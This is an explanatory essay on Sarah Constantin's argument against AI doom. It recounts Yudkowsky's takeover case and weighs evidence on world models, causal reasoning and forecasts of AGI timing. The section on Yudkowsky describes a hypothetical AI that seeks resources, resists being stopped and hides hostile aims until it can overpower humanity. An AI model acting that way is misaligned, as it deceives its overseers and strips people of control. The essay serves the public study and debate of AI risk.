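# Sarah Constantin's "Why I Am Not an AI Doomer" and their position on AI risk

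## The essay and the argument it answers

In April 2023, the mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin published *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* in their newsletter, *Rough Diamonds*. An AI doomer is someone who thinks that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Constantin argued that no such catastrophe was coming soon, because the AI systems of the day lacked what a mind needs to pursue goals, and mainstream research would not soon provide it. In *Rethinking AI*, posted in the same newsletter on May 24, 2024, they wrote that they no longer stood by the essay as written and now expected the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later.

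Constantin knew machine learning from applied work. Their website lists a mathematics degree from Princeton (2010) and a Yale doctorate (2015) in applied harmonic analysis, which studies how to break signals into simpler components. It then lists jobs in data science and machine learning at Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics. Newsletterly's biography, *Sarah Constantin*, mentions work on drug discovery and video analysis for self-driving trucks, as well as time at Nanotronics, a company that built AI-controlled factories. Constantin had also kept two earlier blogs and written a magazine article on the end of Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled at regular intervals.

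Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, set off the debate. Developers first train such a model on an enormous body of writing. They have it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct prediction more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

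Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Writers define it differently, which explains some of the disagreement about how near it is. A former doomer who now admires Constantin's essay writes on the blog The Deep Dish that a true AGI must have its own desires and goals and be able to create new explanations. By that standard, a machine that did every office job on request would still not qualify as AGI.

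Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A system can understand perfectly well what its makers want and still be misaligned, because it may pursue something else.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known case for doom comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who has written about the dangers of AI for about two decades. He set it out in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022, in a *Time* magazine article in March 2023, and in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is the fullest version, though it came out after Constantin's essay. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three opponents of the case whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. They concede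 that the book comes closest to one.

The argument begins with the claim that AI will surpass people. There is no reason to think the human brain is the most capable mind that could exist. *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. An AI good enough at AI research could also help build its own successor, which could help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

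In April 2023, Yudkowsky answered the objection that language models should level off at about the human standard because they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky argued that predicting what a person will write is harder than being the person who writes it. The internet also contains text that no human could predict, such as the results of scientific experiments, and a perfect predictor would have to get those right too. This is correct about the training task, which has no ceiling at human level, but how capable any actual system becomes depends on the data, methods and computing power its builders have.

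The next claim is that such a mind would not share our goals by default. This rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything. It also rests on how modern AIs are trained. Developers reward good behaviour and keep whatever internal machinery produced it, rather than writing the goals in directly, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many surviving descendants, yet most people, even those who know this, do not try to have as many children as possible.

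The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped. For example, a machine built to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and could not prove any if someone switched it off. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on why goal-directed AI might seek power, follows another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, in separating two claims that are often made together: that power would help with a wide range of goals, and that superintelligent agents would actually seek it. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help with most human projects, but plenty of people who know this never try to get rich. To reach the second claim, one must also assume that the agent plans far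 ahead, notices that power would serve its goals, and acts on this without much else holding it back.

Yudkowsky's last claim is that people would not get to correct a first failure. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. They can do this with a weak AI that has bad goals, because the harm it does is limited. A badly aligned AI strong enough to overpower humanity would leave nobody to apply the lesson. Good behavior beforehand would not prove much, since a system with hostile aims would do best to look harmless until it was strong enough to win. This argument assumes a fairly sharp line between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to stop. If abilities rise gradually, developers may see many partial failures first. Yudkowsky answers that the lessons from those failures will not carry over, because the worst problems appear only in systems that are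 already dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports its case with vague theory illustrated by long parables and analogies. This objection is strongest against the claim about goals. The evolution example shows that selection can produce creatures with aims other than the ones it selected for, but not how often this will happen when people do the selecting, can inspect the results and can start again. Constantin's essay disputed a premise about timing instead of pressing this objection, and it left most of the argument unchallenged.

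### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that month, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that the letter asked for too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

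Even people with a milder manner gave high estimates of the danger. *AI 8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter from that April, reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was arguing for the pause, put the chance that each new large model would kill everyone at between 1% and 50%, with 7% as his best single guess. It also covers a poll on threats to humanity in which 46% of Americans were concerned about AI, 39% about an asteroid impact, and 62% about climate change. Polls also found broad support among Americans for a pause. OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5.

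The most relevant news for an essay about whether AI could pursue goals was the release of two small programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* dates their open-source releases to March 30 and April 2, respectively. Both used ordinary code to keep GPT-4 working after its first answer. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Auto-GPT has GPT-4 write a list of tasks, put them in order and carry them out, with plug-ins for browsing the internet. Because a language model on its own keeps no running record of a project, the program stores its progress in an outside memory and feeds it back, so that GPT-4 can assess the progress, correct itself and add new tasks. The venture capitalist behind BabyAGI had GPT-4 write the program's code.

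Auto-GPT became very popular but did not work very well. By the time of that April newsletter, it had 74,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 65,000 for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The newsletter quotes the AI researcher Jim Fan, who found that Auto-GPT could handle some simple, well-defined tasks but was unreliable most of the time on harder, more useful ones. Fan blamed the limits of GPT-4 itself and doubted that better prompting could overcome them. Mowshowitz thought it was too early to tell, since people had tried only the most basic ways of building such a wrapper.

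The same newsletter describes a planning test that made the sceptics' point more precisely. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave GPT-4 puzzles about rearranging toy blocks. It solved about 30% of them, while earlier models had solved about 5%. Kambhampati then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, keeping the logic of each puzzle the same, and the score fell to 3%. He concluded that GPT-4 was mostly matching patterns from its training data. The newsletter notes, reasonably, that people also rely on meaningful names, and that we would need to know how far human scores drop under the same change. Still, traditional planning software can solve such puzzles every time. In April 2023, some measurements therefore supported doubts about whether language models could plan, although GPT-4 had also scored much higher than earlier models on the original puzzles.

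### What Constantin granted and what they denied

Constantin shared much of Yudkowsky's view. The essay uses "agency" to mean pursuing goals in the world coherently and persistently by reasoning about what one's actions will cause. The Deep Dish reports Constantin's view that agency is what makes humans so powerful and so dangerous. An AI that had it would be dangerous for the same reason. Readers also took the essay to accept that alignment is hard, and one was dismayed that Constantin conceded this while disputing how near AGI was. In 2024, Constantin recalled having assumed that anyone with enough insight to take AI beyond what scale alone could offer would also see that machine superintelligence was "a catastrophically bad idea". This assumption implies that Constantin thought the danger was real.

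The essay left open the possibility of AGI, calling the kind of advance that doomers fear "of course not impossible", but denied that the research of 2023 was close to producing one. Constantin later summarised the argument as resting mostly on doubt that machine-learning models were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even of the animal intelligence that keeps a creature alive. In a passage that The Deep Dish quotes, someone trying to mend a gadget runs through the usual tricks on autopilot without success, then stops, looks at it afresh and sees how the parts fit together. Constantin held that this last step differs in kind from trial and error. The essay also named particular abilities that AI lacked, including a grasp of cause and effect, and concluded that machines with real agency were probably more than a decade away.

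Constantin's disagreement with Yudkowsky is narrow. Constantin could accept that AI might one day surpass people, that its goals might not be ours and that a first failure might be final, and still not be alarmed, because nobody was yet building the kind of AI those claims are about. Yudkowsky's step about resources and self-protection shows why agency mattered so much to the disagreement. A text predictor without agency might describe in detail how power would help with some goal and never act to get any. Yudkowsky's conclusion is conditional, as in the title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it could be true even if such an AI is a long way off. A long wait would affect how much time people have to prepare, and whether halting the research of 2023 would have averted anything.

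Other sceptics dispute far more than Constantin does. The blog The Deep Dish also argues that AGI is not close, but adds that superintelligence is an incoherent concept and that the orthogonality thesis is probably wrong. The objection to orthogonality comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that any mind able to create explanations can also work its way towards better moral ones. The blog concedes that humans have had this ability for millennia and still run factory farms. Someone who holds all three views can give up one and still have reasons not to worry. Constantin's reassurance rested mainly on the state of AI research, so new results could weaken it in a way that they could not weaken an argument about the nature of morality.

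Constantin's agreement with the later steps was also weaker than it appears. In 2024 they admitted they had given little serious thought to what would follow if AGI arrived. Until very recently they had sympathised with the view that such speculation was a kind of theology, like counting angels on the head of a pin. In 2023 they had not contested Yudkowsky's claims about superintelligent machines, largely because they did not expect to need an opinion on them.

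## The three abilities Constantin said AI lacked

The essay argued that agency, in Constantin's sense, takes three abilities. An agent needs a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are and how they behave. It needs causal reasoning to work out what would happen if it acted. It also needs goal robustness across ontologies, meaning that its goals stay the same when its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, changes. Constantin thought the systems of 2023 lacked all three abilities. Constantin treated each one as necessary, so their argument holds if even one is missing.

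### World models

A language model learns from training which words go together. Constantin doubted that it also learns a world model, a picture of the things the words describe. A system without a world model could finish "the glass fell off the table and" with "broke", because those words often come in that order. A system with one could also work out what happens to a glass that lands on a mattress. But a single right answer isn't enough to tell the two systems apart, since the training data may have contained it. One reader of the essay thought that looking inside the network wouldn't help either, because although a world model would make the weights somewhat different, nobody could point to the weights that made the difference.

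Researchers have since found ways to look for world models in an AI's behaviour. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based their test on the history of astronomy. Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the planets' positions. Newton later found laws that explained those patterns and also applied to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

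The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor. To see what law of gravity its predictions implied, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

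Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well while understanding little. Networks trained on 20 million games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers had a network reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move, which was little use for other tasks. On a new task, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer. The trained transformer gave matching answers about 70% of the time, no more often than one that had not been trained on any games.

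These experiments show that a model can predict accurately without grasping what underlies the data, but they don't rule out that prediction can lead to such a grasp. The networks were small, and each was trained on only one narrow kind of data, whereas a language model is trained on physics textbooks as well as descriptions of orbits. Vafa and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models combined facts scattered across their training data and used them in later tasks.

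In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where an action taken from a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. By a world model, they mean an estimate of those probabilities.

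The proof extracts this model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We can tell the agent to pull it ten times and get either at most three openings or more than three, whichever it likes. A capable agent will go for the likelier result. If we repeat this with other cut-offs, the point at which its choice flips tells us roughly how often the lever works. The agent's choices therefore contain the probability, even if nobody ever asked for it. In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

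√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability and n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The agent's shortfall is δ, so an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with no shortfall, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51, and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Agents that handle longer goals must have better models. But Richens and colleagues proved that agents whose goals concern only the next moment need no world model.

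They also tried the method on an agent in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a model with a low average error. The proof is limited to agents that can see the full state of their environment, though a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes this restriction. The proof also shows only that a model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, and the agent might not use it to plan.

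The theorem supports Constantin's view that agency requires a world model. Constantin reasoned that AI had no adequate world model and so could not be an agent. But given the theorem, an AI's success at many different long tasks would be evidence that it has a world model. That success wouldn't be proof, because real work doesn't take place in a small, unchanging world with a fixed list of states.

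The two results can both be right because they rest on different meanings of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to many kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. The orbit network would pass a test that required only good predictions. It failed because Vafa and colleagues also required a system to use the same underlying picture in every task. Constantin's contrast between knowing things and knowing which words go together is closer to this stricter standard.

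### Causal reasoning

Constantin next claimed that an agent must be able to think "I need to do such-and-such, to get to my goal", and that this takes causal reasoning, not just noticing what tends to happen together.

A reader illustrated the difference with wind and trees. Suppose someone keeps a record for a hundred days. On fifty of them there is wind and the trees sway, and on the other fifty there is neither. The record fits the theory that wind moves trees and the theory that trees make wind by waving their branches equally well. More days of the same kind won't help, because both theories predict the same record. But someone who can act could tie the branches down and see whether the wind stops.

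Noticing which event came first doesn't always reveal the cause either. Another reader mentioned a baseball player who wore odd socks because he had once played better in them. The socks came before the good game, but they probably didn't cause it. This reader doubted that people are born with a sense of causation. Someone else replied that people can have a skill without being able to explain it, since anyone who catches a ball has in effect predicted its path, but few could write down the equations.

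If watching isn't enough to learn about causes, a system that learns only from text seems likely to struggle. One reader agreed with Constantin that companies would invest little in robots, but replied that an AI could also learn by acting in video games, where it can cheaply try something and see what happens. Developers had already trained AIs on multiplayer games. What an AI learns about causes in a game may not hold in a chemistry laboratory, but the reply shows that an AI can learn from its own actions without a body. An AI that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message can also learn this way.

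Text is also a better source than a hundred days of watching trees, because it contains reports of what happened when people acted, including the experimental results that Yudkowsky mentioned in his argument about prediction. A model can learn from these reports that tying down branches doesn't stop the wind. It is harder to establish whether a model can design a good experiment on a question nobody has written about.

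Richens and colleagues help clarify how much causal knowledge an agent needs. An agent that can predict the result of each of its actions already has much of what Constantin asked for, but it may still not know how the things around it affect each other. If one feature of the world causes another at the same moment, an agent can learn which combination of the two will follow each action, and reach any goal that involves them, without knowing which is the cause. This ignorance would matter if the world changed. For example, someone who believed that trees make wind would expect calm weather after loggers cleared the forest. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Success at many tasks in a familiar setting is therefore weaker evidence of causal understanding than success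 in a setting whose workings have changed.

### Goal robustness across ontologies

Constantin thought that an agent must be able to keep its goal when its understanding of the world changes, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could. For example, a doctor who learned medicine when physicians explained illness as an imbalance of four bodily fluids might describe the goal of making patients well as balancing their fluids. When medicine abandons that theory, the doctor can keep the goal and describe it in new terms. A machine whose only goal was to balance the four fluids would have nothing left to pursue, or would go on balancing them while patients died.

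Constantin had been thinking about this since at least 2017, when they asked in the post *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* how a machine could learn a general truth such as "all men are mortal". It would first need to know what counts as a man. Suppose its data are images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image is a list of 4,096 brightness values, and "man" might be the set of lists that resemble one another in a certain way. If someone upgrades the camera to 128 by 128 pixels, each image becomes a list of 16,384 values, and the old definition applies to none of the new images.

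An engineer could keep the old definition working by shrinking each new image to the old size, but this would throw away the new detail. A shop mannequin might pass for a man at 64 by 64 pixels and be obviously plastic at 128 by 128. A machine whose goal was to protect men should then stop protecting the mannequin, but nothing in the old definition would lead it to do so. Constantin called a cluster of similar-looking data a percept, and reserved the word "concept" for something that still works when the data change. They admitted that they didn't know what concepts were, and doubted that networks would discover them unaided. They thought image recognition worked well partly because researchers had built some understanding of vision into the networks' design.

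A reader of that post replied that networks were already finding concepts by themselves. In one image generator, researchers could isolate the internal code for wearing glasses and use it to put glasses on a different face. OpenAI had trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. The reader also made the fair request that Constantin's side name in advance a task that would require concepts, so that they could not redefine "concept" each time a machine succeeded. Someone else pointed out that a concept a network learns for one task may be useful in another only by luck.

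The 2023 essay similarly argued that a chess engine that has learned from positions in one format generally can't use its knowledge when they come in another. A reader objected that this was easy to fix by attaching a vision network, which would let the engine play from pictures of the board. Another answered that this joins two AIs with connecting code, and that the chess engine still can't read a picture. A third thought the combined system was what mattered, since a single brain cell isn't an agent either.

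The third reader is right that a combined system can be just as capable, and just as dangerous, as a single network. But the programmer who wrote the connecting code already knew that the picture and the list of pieces showed the same game. An agent facing an unforeseen change would have to make that connection itself. A better counterexample, also from the first reader, is that translation systems can translate between two languages without having seen direct translations between them. In that case, a single network has learned something the languages share.

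Language models have made the pixel version of the problem less pressing, because users state goals in ordinary words, and "keep the patient healthy" doesn't depend on an image format. But models don't always treat two descriptions of the same thing alike. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule when researchers presented it in different ways. GPT-4 failed similarly in 2023, when its performance on block puzzles collapsed after Kambhampati changed the names. Neither experiment tested whether a system would keep a goal through such a change. The theorem about general agents doesn't address this either, because it defines goals in terms of a fixed list of states. There is much less evidence on this ability, for or against, than on the other two.

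### Can a prompt call up agency?

One reader accepted that agency requires these abilities but thought it might be latent in a model until a prompt required it. On this view, a model needs no goals of its own and starts to plan when somebody gives it a task that requires planning. Another reader objected that a prompt can require agency without supplying it, and a model that lacks the ability will do the task badly. The first replied that they meant a model that already had the ability, and conceded that the models of the time probably did not. They worried that nobody would notice when a later model did.

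Auto-GPT was a crude test of this idea, and it was unreliable on harder tasks, as the second reader would have predicted. Developers have kept the same basic design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as systems that developers first optimise to predict text and then adapt for control by adding tools and surrounding software. It argues that brains developed the other way round, with prediction as a by-product of control. The join between model and software makes these agents easier to govern but is also a bottleneck.

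The blog The Deep Dish drew on Constantin's essay in 2025, but by then its author no longer shared all of Constantin's doubts. The author argued that language models had become so good at predicting text that they must have learned something about causes and how the world behaves. The author still denied that they were agents, but for a different reason from Constantin's. Living things act because they will die if they don't keep variables such as temperature and blood pressure within certain limits. Even an amoeba has to regulate itself in this way. In the author's view, a language model can play the part of an agent but can't want anything, because it has nothing at stake. Its mistakes don't threaten its existence, and its weights stay frozen while people use it.

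This idea of agency differs from Constantin's, since an amoeba has a great deal at stake without reasoning about the consequences of its actions, and a machine might reason about them very well with nothing at stake. Other definitions don't refer to inner life at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) quotes one from MacDermott and others, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing some goal. For example, a mouse in a maze is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its turns by assuming it is after the cheese. A language model could qualify in the same way.

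Hundreds of people responded to the blog, and the Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* collects the main objections. Several concerned reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results instead of for matching text. One reader argued that evolution gave humans agency because it was useful, and that enough reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. Another said that even if the language model doesn't care about anything, the agent that developers build from it is trying to maximise its reward. A third thought it didn't matter whether AI really wanted anything, because a superintelligent system that behaved as if it had dangerous goals would do as much damage as one that really had them.

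Constantin replied that reinforcement learning had produced a superhuman Go player because a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear, and that almost nothing in real life is like this. Constantin expected specialised "quasi-agents", good at well-defined tasks and poor at messy ones. In 2025, there was some evidence for this view. Deep Dish discusses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which AI agents matched people on hour-long tasks at least half the time. The agents did worse on messier tasks, which were more like real work, and they still had trouble ordering a burrito. But Constantin acknowledged that the agents were improving on messy tasks too, and called the position on agency a strong hunch.

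Those measurements are now out of date. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That requires keeping to a goal through many steps and correcting course when something fails, which is a large part of what Constantin meant by agency. Software is still a favourable case, because programs can usually be tested, and a day's work doesn't show what a system would do over a year. No such achievement could persuade someone who thinks an agent must have something at stake. But the third reader's point applies here. Yudkowsky's argument depends on what an AI would do to reach its goals, and a machine that pursued them competently would be dangerous whether or not it could want anything.

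## Why Constantin expected a long wait, and why that meant little alarm

Constantin thought the ability that AI lacked in 2023 would still be missing in 2024, because of how AI researchers build their careers and what companies are willing to pay for. *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a post recommending the essay on the forum LessWrong, puts Constantin's expected wait for AGI with agency at more than ten years, which means after April 2033. That figure is the poster's summary of the essay.

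### Who would make the advance

Constantin thought nearly everyone working on AI belonged to the "armies of machine learning researchers and engineers" who made incremental improvements to neural networks because that work brought immediate professional success. Constantin did not expect this work to produce agency, and thought that would require "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to spend years on a distant idea of true AGI while the rest of the field ignored them.

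In 2024, Constantin recalled assuming that it was "career suicide" for a researcher to depart from the usual approach, and that nobody would fund one who did. In the 2010s, the engineers who trained the models and the people who talked about AGI had seemed to be separate groups.

This expectation came from a low opinion of institutions in general. Constantin believed that people often fail to do things that are possible and would be very valuable. For example, nuclear power never became widespread, and gene therapy stalled for more than a decade. So the fortune to be made from AGI did not prove that anyone would build it. Nuclear power and gene therapy are not close parallels to AI, since regulators did much to slow both and nobody was restraining AI research in that way in 2023. Constantin gave up this view of the industry a year later.

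Robots were a separate obstacle. A robot is an obvious way to let an AI learn about causes by acting, but Constantin saw no business case for robots that learn. Training them in simulations had a poor record, and training them in the real world was expensive. They also need costly chips, so they could not compete on price with ordinary factory robots that repeat programmed movements. Even ordinary robots were common only in the electronics and car industries. Meanwhile, companies could make plenty of money from chatbots and image generators.

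### How far scale could go

Perhaps nobody needed a new idea, and much larger language models would acquire the missing abilities by themselves. In April 2023, Constantin, in *"Scaling Laws" for AI And Some Implications*, estimated how much larger they could get by 2030. Researchers had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls steadily as developers use more computing power or data:

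loss = C × X^a

Here X is the amount of computing power or data, C is a constant, and a is a negative number that researchers estimate from experiments. Multiplying X by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^a. If a were −0.05, for instance, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times by about 29%.

Constantin then worked out an upper limit for X. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations. The speed of AI chips was doubling every 2.31 years, which would make them nearly ten times faster by 2030, and big AI companies might buy about a hundred times as many. Together, these allowed roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power, far smaller than the roughly hundred-million-fold increase since 2012 in the computing power used to train leading models. Data had a similar limit. The largest training sets held about a trillion words, while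 the internet held about nine trillion words of good quality and less than a thousand trillion of poor quality.

The limit on computing power rested on the assumption that world chip production would not grow much, which has not held. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says the computing power available worldwide is tripling every year. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in a little over six years, although no single model gets all of it.

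Constantin also warned that a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips, so the scaling laws give a minimum rate of progress, not a maximum. The equation doesn't specify the loss, if any, at which a model would begin to reason about causes. The essay also relied on the claim that bigger models would still lack agency, which Constantin's estimate of the limit on model size could not show.

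### The argument step by step

Constantin did not number the steps of the argument. This is a reconstruction:

1. To pursue goals well enough to threaten humanity, an AI needs a world model, causal reasoning and goals that survive a change of concepts.
2. The AI of 2023 lacks at least one of these.
3. Larger models and small improvements will not supply what is missing.
4. For at least ten years, nearly all AI researchers and money will go into larger models and small improvements.
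5. The few people trying something else will not succeed within ten years.
6. So AI with agency is more than ten years away.
7. A danger more than ten years away is no reason for alarm now.
8. So AI is no reason for alarm now.

The first five premises support the sixth step, which Constantin thought probable but not certain. But small doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance that all five were true. The sixth step would be at least that likely, since AGI could be slow to arrive for some other reason.

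The third premise matters most. If larger models and small improvements are enough to reach AGI, it makes no difference how the field treats its mavericks. The incentives Constantin described would even bring AGI closer, because many well-paid engineers would already be doing the right work.

Nothing in the first six steps supports the seventh. The essay's title also depends on the seventh step, because someone can be a doomer whether they expect the catastrophe in five years or in fifty.

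### Does a long wait make AI safe?

The reader who was dismayed by Constantin's concession on alignment objected to the seventh step. The reader wrote that someone who believes alignment is extremely hard and AGI is far off should probably still count as a doomer and be very worried.

The reader is right that the argument has a gap, though there are ways to fill it. One is to expect researchers to solve alignment during the wait, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that alignment is extremely hard. Another is to think that nobody can do useful safety work until they know what an AI with agency looks like. This is more plausible, but it is a reason to postpone the work rather than to feel safe. Even ten years might not be long enough. Wiblin argues that if AGI does not arrive until 2036, society will still have very little time to absorb the shock without falling into violence or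 authoritarian rule.

At the end of the essay, Constantin suggested that people could prevent the advance by finding the AI dreamers, who tend to publish their ideas, and talking to them one by one. If the debate did not split into two hostile camps, Constantin thought it might be "remarkably tractable" to persuade a handful of people not to try too hard to get their theories noticed.

Another reader thought this directly answered their own main objection, which was that investment in AI would grow enormously. Even if machine learning never produced the missing abilities by itself, they expected that in fifteen years the world's best minds would be excited about AGI and top researchers would be working on whatever was missing, which would make the fourth premise false. Constantin's proposal helps because money cannot buy an idea that nobody has had, and the few people likely to have it might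 agree to keep quiet.

The reader still found the proposal hopeful, but it needs persuasion to succeed almost every time. If there are twenty such people and each has a 90% chance of being persuaded, the chance that all twenty agree is only about 12%. Someone who refuses may still fail, but more people will try as more money becomes available. The proposal also depends on the third premise. If ordinary engineering can produce agency, the people to persuade are large numbers of engineers rather than a few dreamers. Wiblin's page lists a 2026 statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Many people in the industry are therefore open to the worry, but they are far more than a handful, and calling for such an effort doesn't commit them to stopping.

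The reader who worried that nobody would notice when a model became capable of agency concluded that we should act as if AGI were near. They compared our situation to walking towards a cliff in the dark, where it would be foolish to assume the edge is miles away. But the comparison understates the downside of caution. A walker who slows down loses a few minutes, whereas halting AI research would also delay whatever good it might do. Without evidence that AGI is close, the same reasoning would have justified a halt in 1990.

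The doubt about noticing has held up better. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale for software tasks, because METR could not design standard tests that were hard enough. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that we "are flying blind". Constantin could point to things AI plainly could not do in 2023, but by 2026 it was harder to find a test that would show transformative AI was still far off.

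### April 2033 and the forecasts of 2026

Recent forecasts fall on both sides of Constantin's ten-year mark. None uses Constantin's definition of agency, so the comparison is rough.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave his forecast in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That makes it slightly less likely than not by April 2033. His most likely date is 2031, earlier than his 50% date because his forecast has a long tail of later dates. His definition does not mention agency, but he thinks AI is already clever enough for these jobs in one sense, and lists its weakness as an agent among the things holding it back. An AI that met his standard would probably meet much of Constantin's.

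Alexander also separates the date of AGI from the danger. He defines a point of no return, after which people could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 50% chance that it will come within ten years of AGI. In his most likely scenario, it comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. At companies' current level of safety effort, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that human potential will be permanently damaged in some other way, such as by a dictatorship. The total chance of either outcome is 44%.

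Alexander's view is a good counterexample to the seventh premise, since he expects the decisive danger to be more than ten years away and is still quite worried about it. He also thinks that a good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power could make doom 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre, rushed one. On that view, a long wait makes people safer if they use it to work on alignment.

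In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gave a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field.

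Patel's reasoning contradicts Constantin's account of who makes advances. Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years, and that researchers mostly combine existing ideas and see what works, which AI is now very good at. Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. A friend of Patel's who works in AI argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. If the missing abilities are like the transformer, nobody needs to spend years working outside the mainstream to find them, because a great many AIs can search for them continuously.

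The advances Constantin thought AI still needed may not be like the transformer. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Constantin made a similar distinction between trying the usual tricks on a broken gadget and seeing it in a new way. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that laboratories care more about whether a method works than whether anyone understands why. This reply is strong for any ability a laboratory can measure, but weaker for goals that persist when an AI's concepts change, because searching for a method requires a way to recognize success, and nobody has an agreed test for such goals.

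Two of Wiblin's reasons for thinking that AGI might still take until the mid-2030s resemble Constantin's. Current models may lack some crucial ability that present methods cannot easily train, such as original insight, which might require a deeper world model. And by 2030 the AI industry will be using so many of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from other industries. But Wiblin points out that useful AI agents arrived in late 2025 without any visible progress on world models or the other supposed obstacles. As far as he knows, more data, computing power and reinforcement learning were enough. That counts against the third premise, at least for the well-specified tasks these agents do best.

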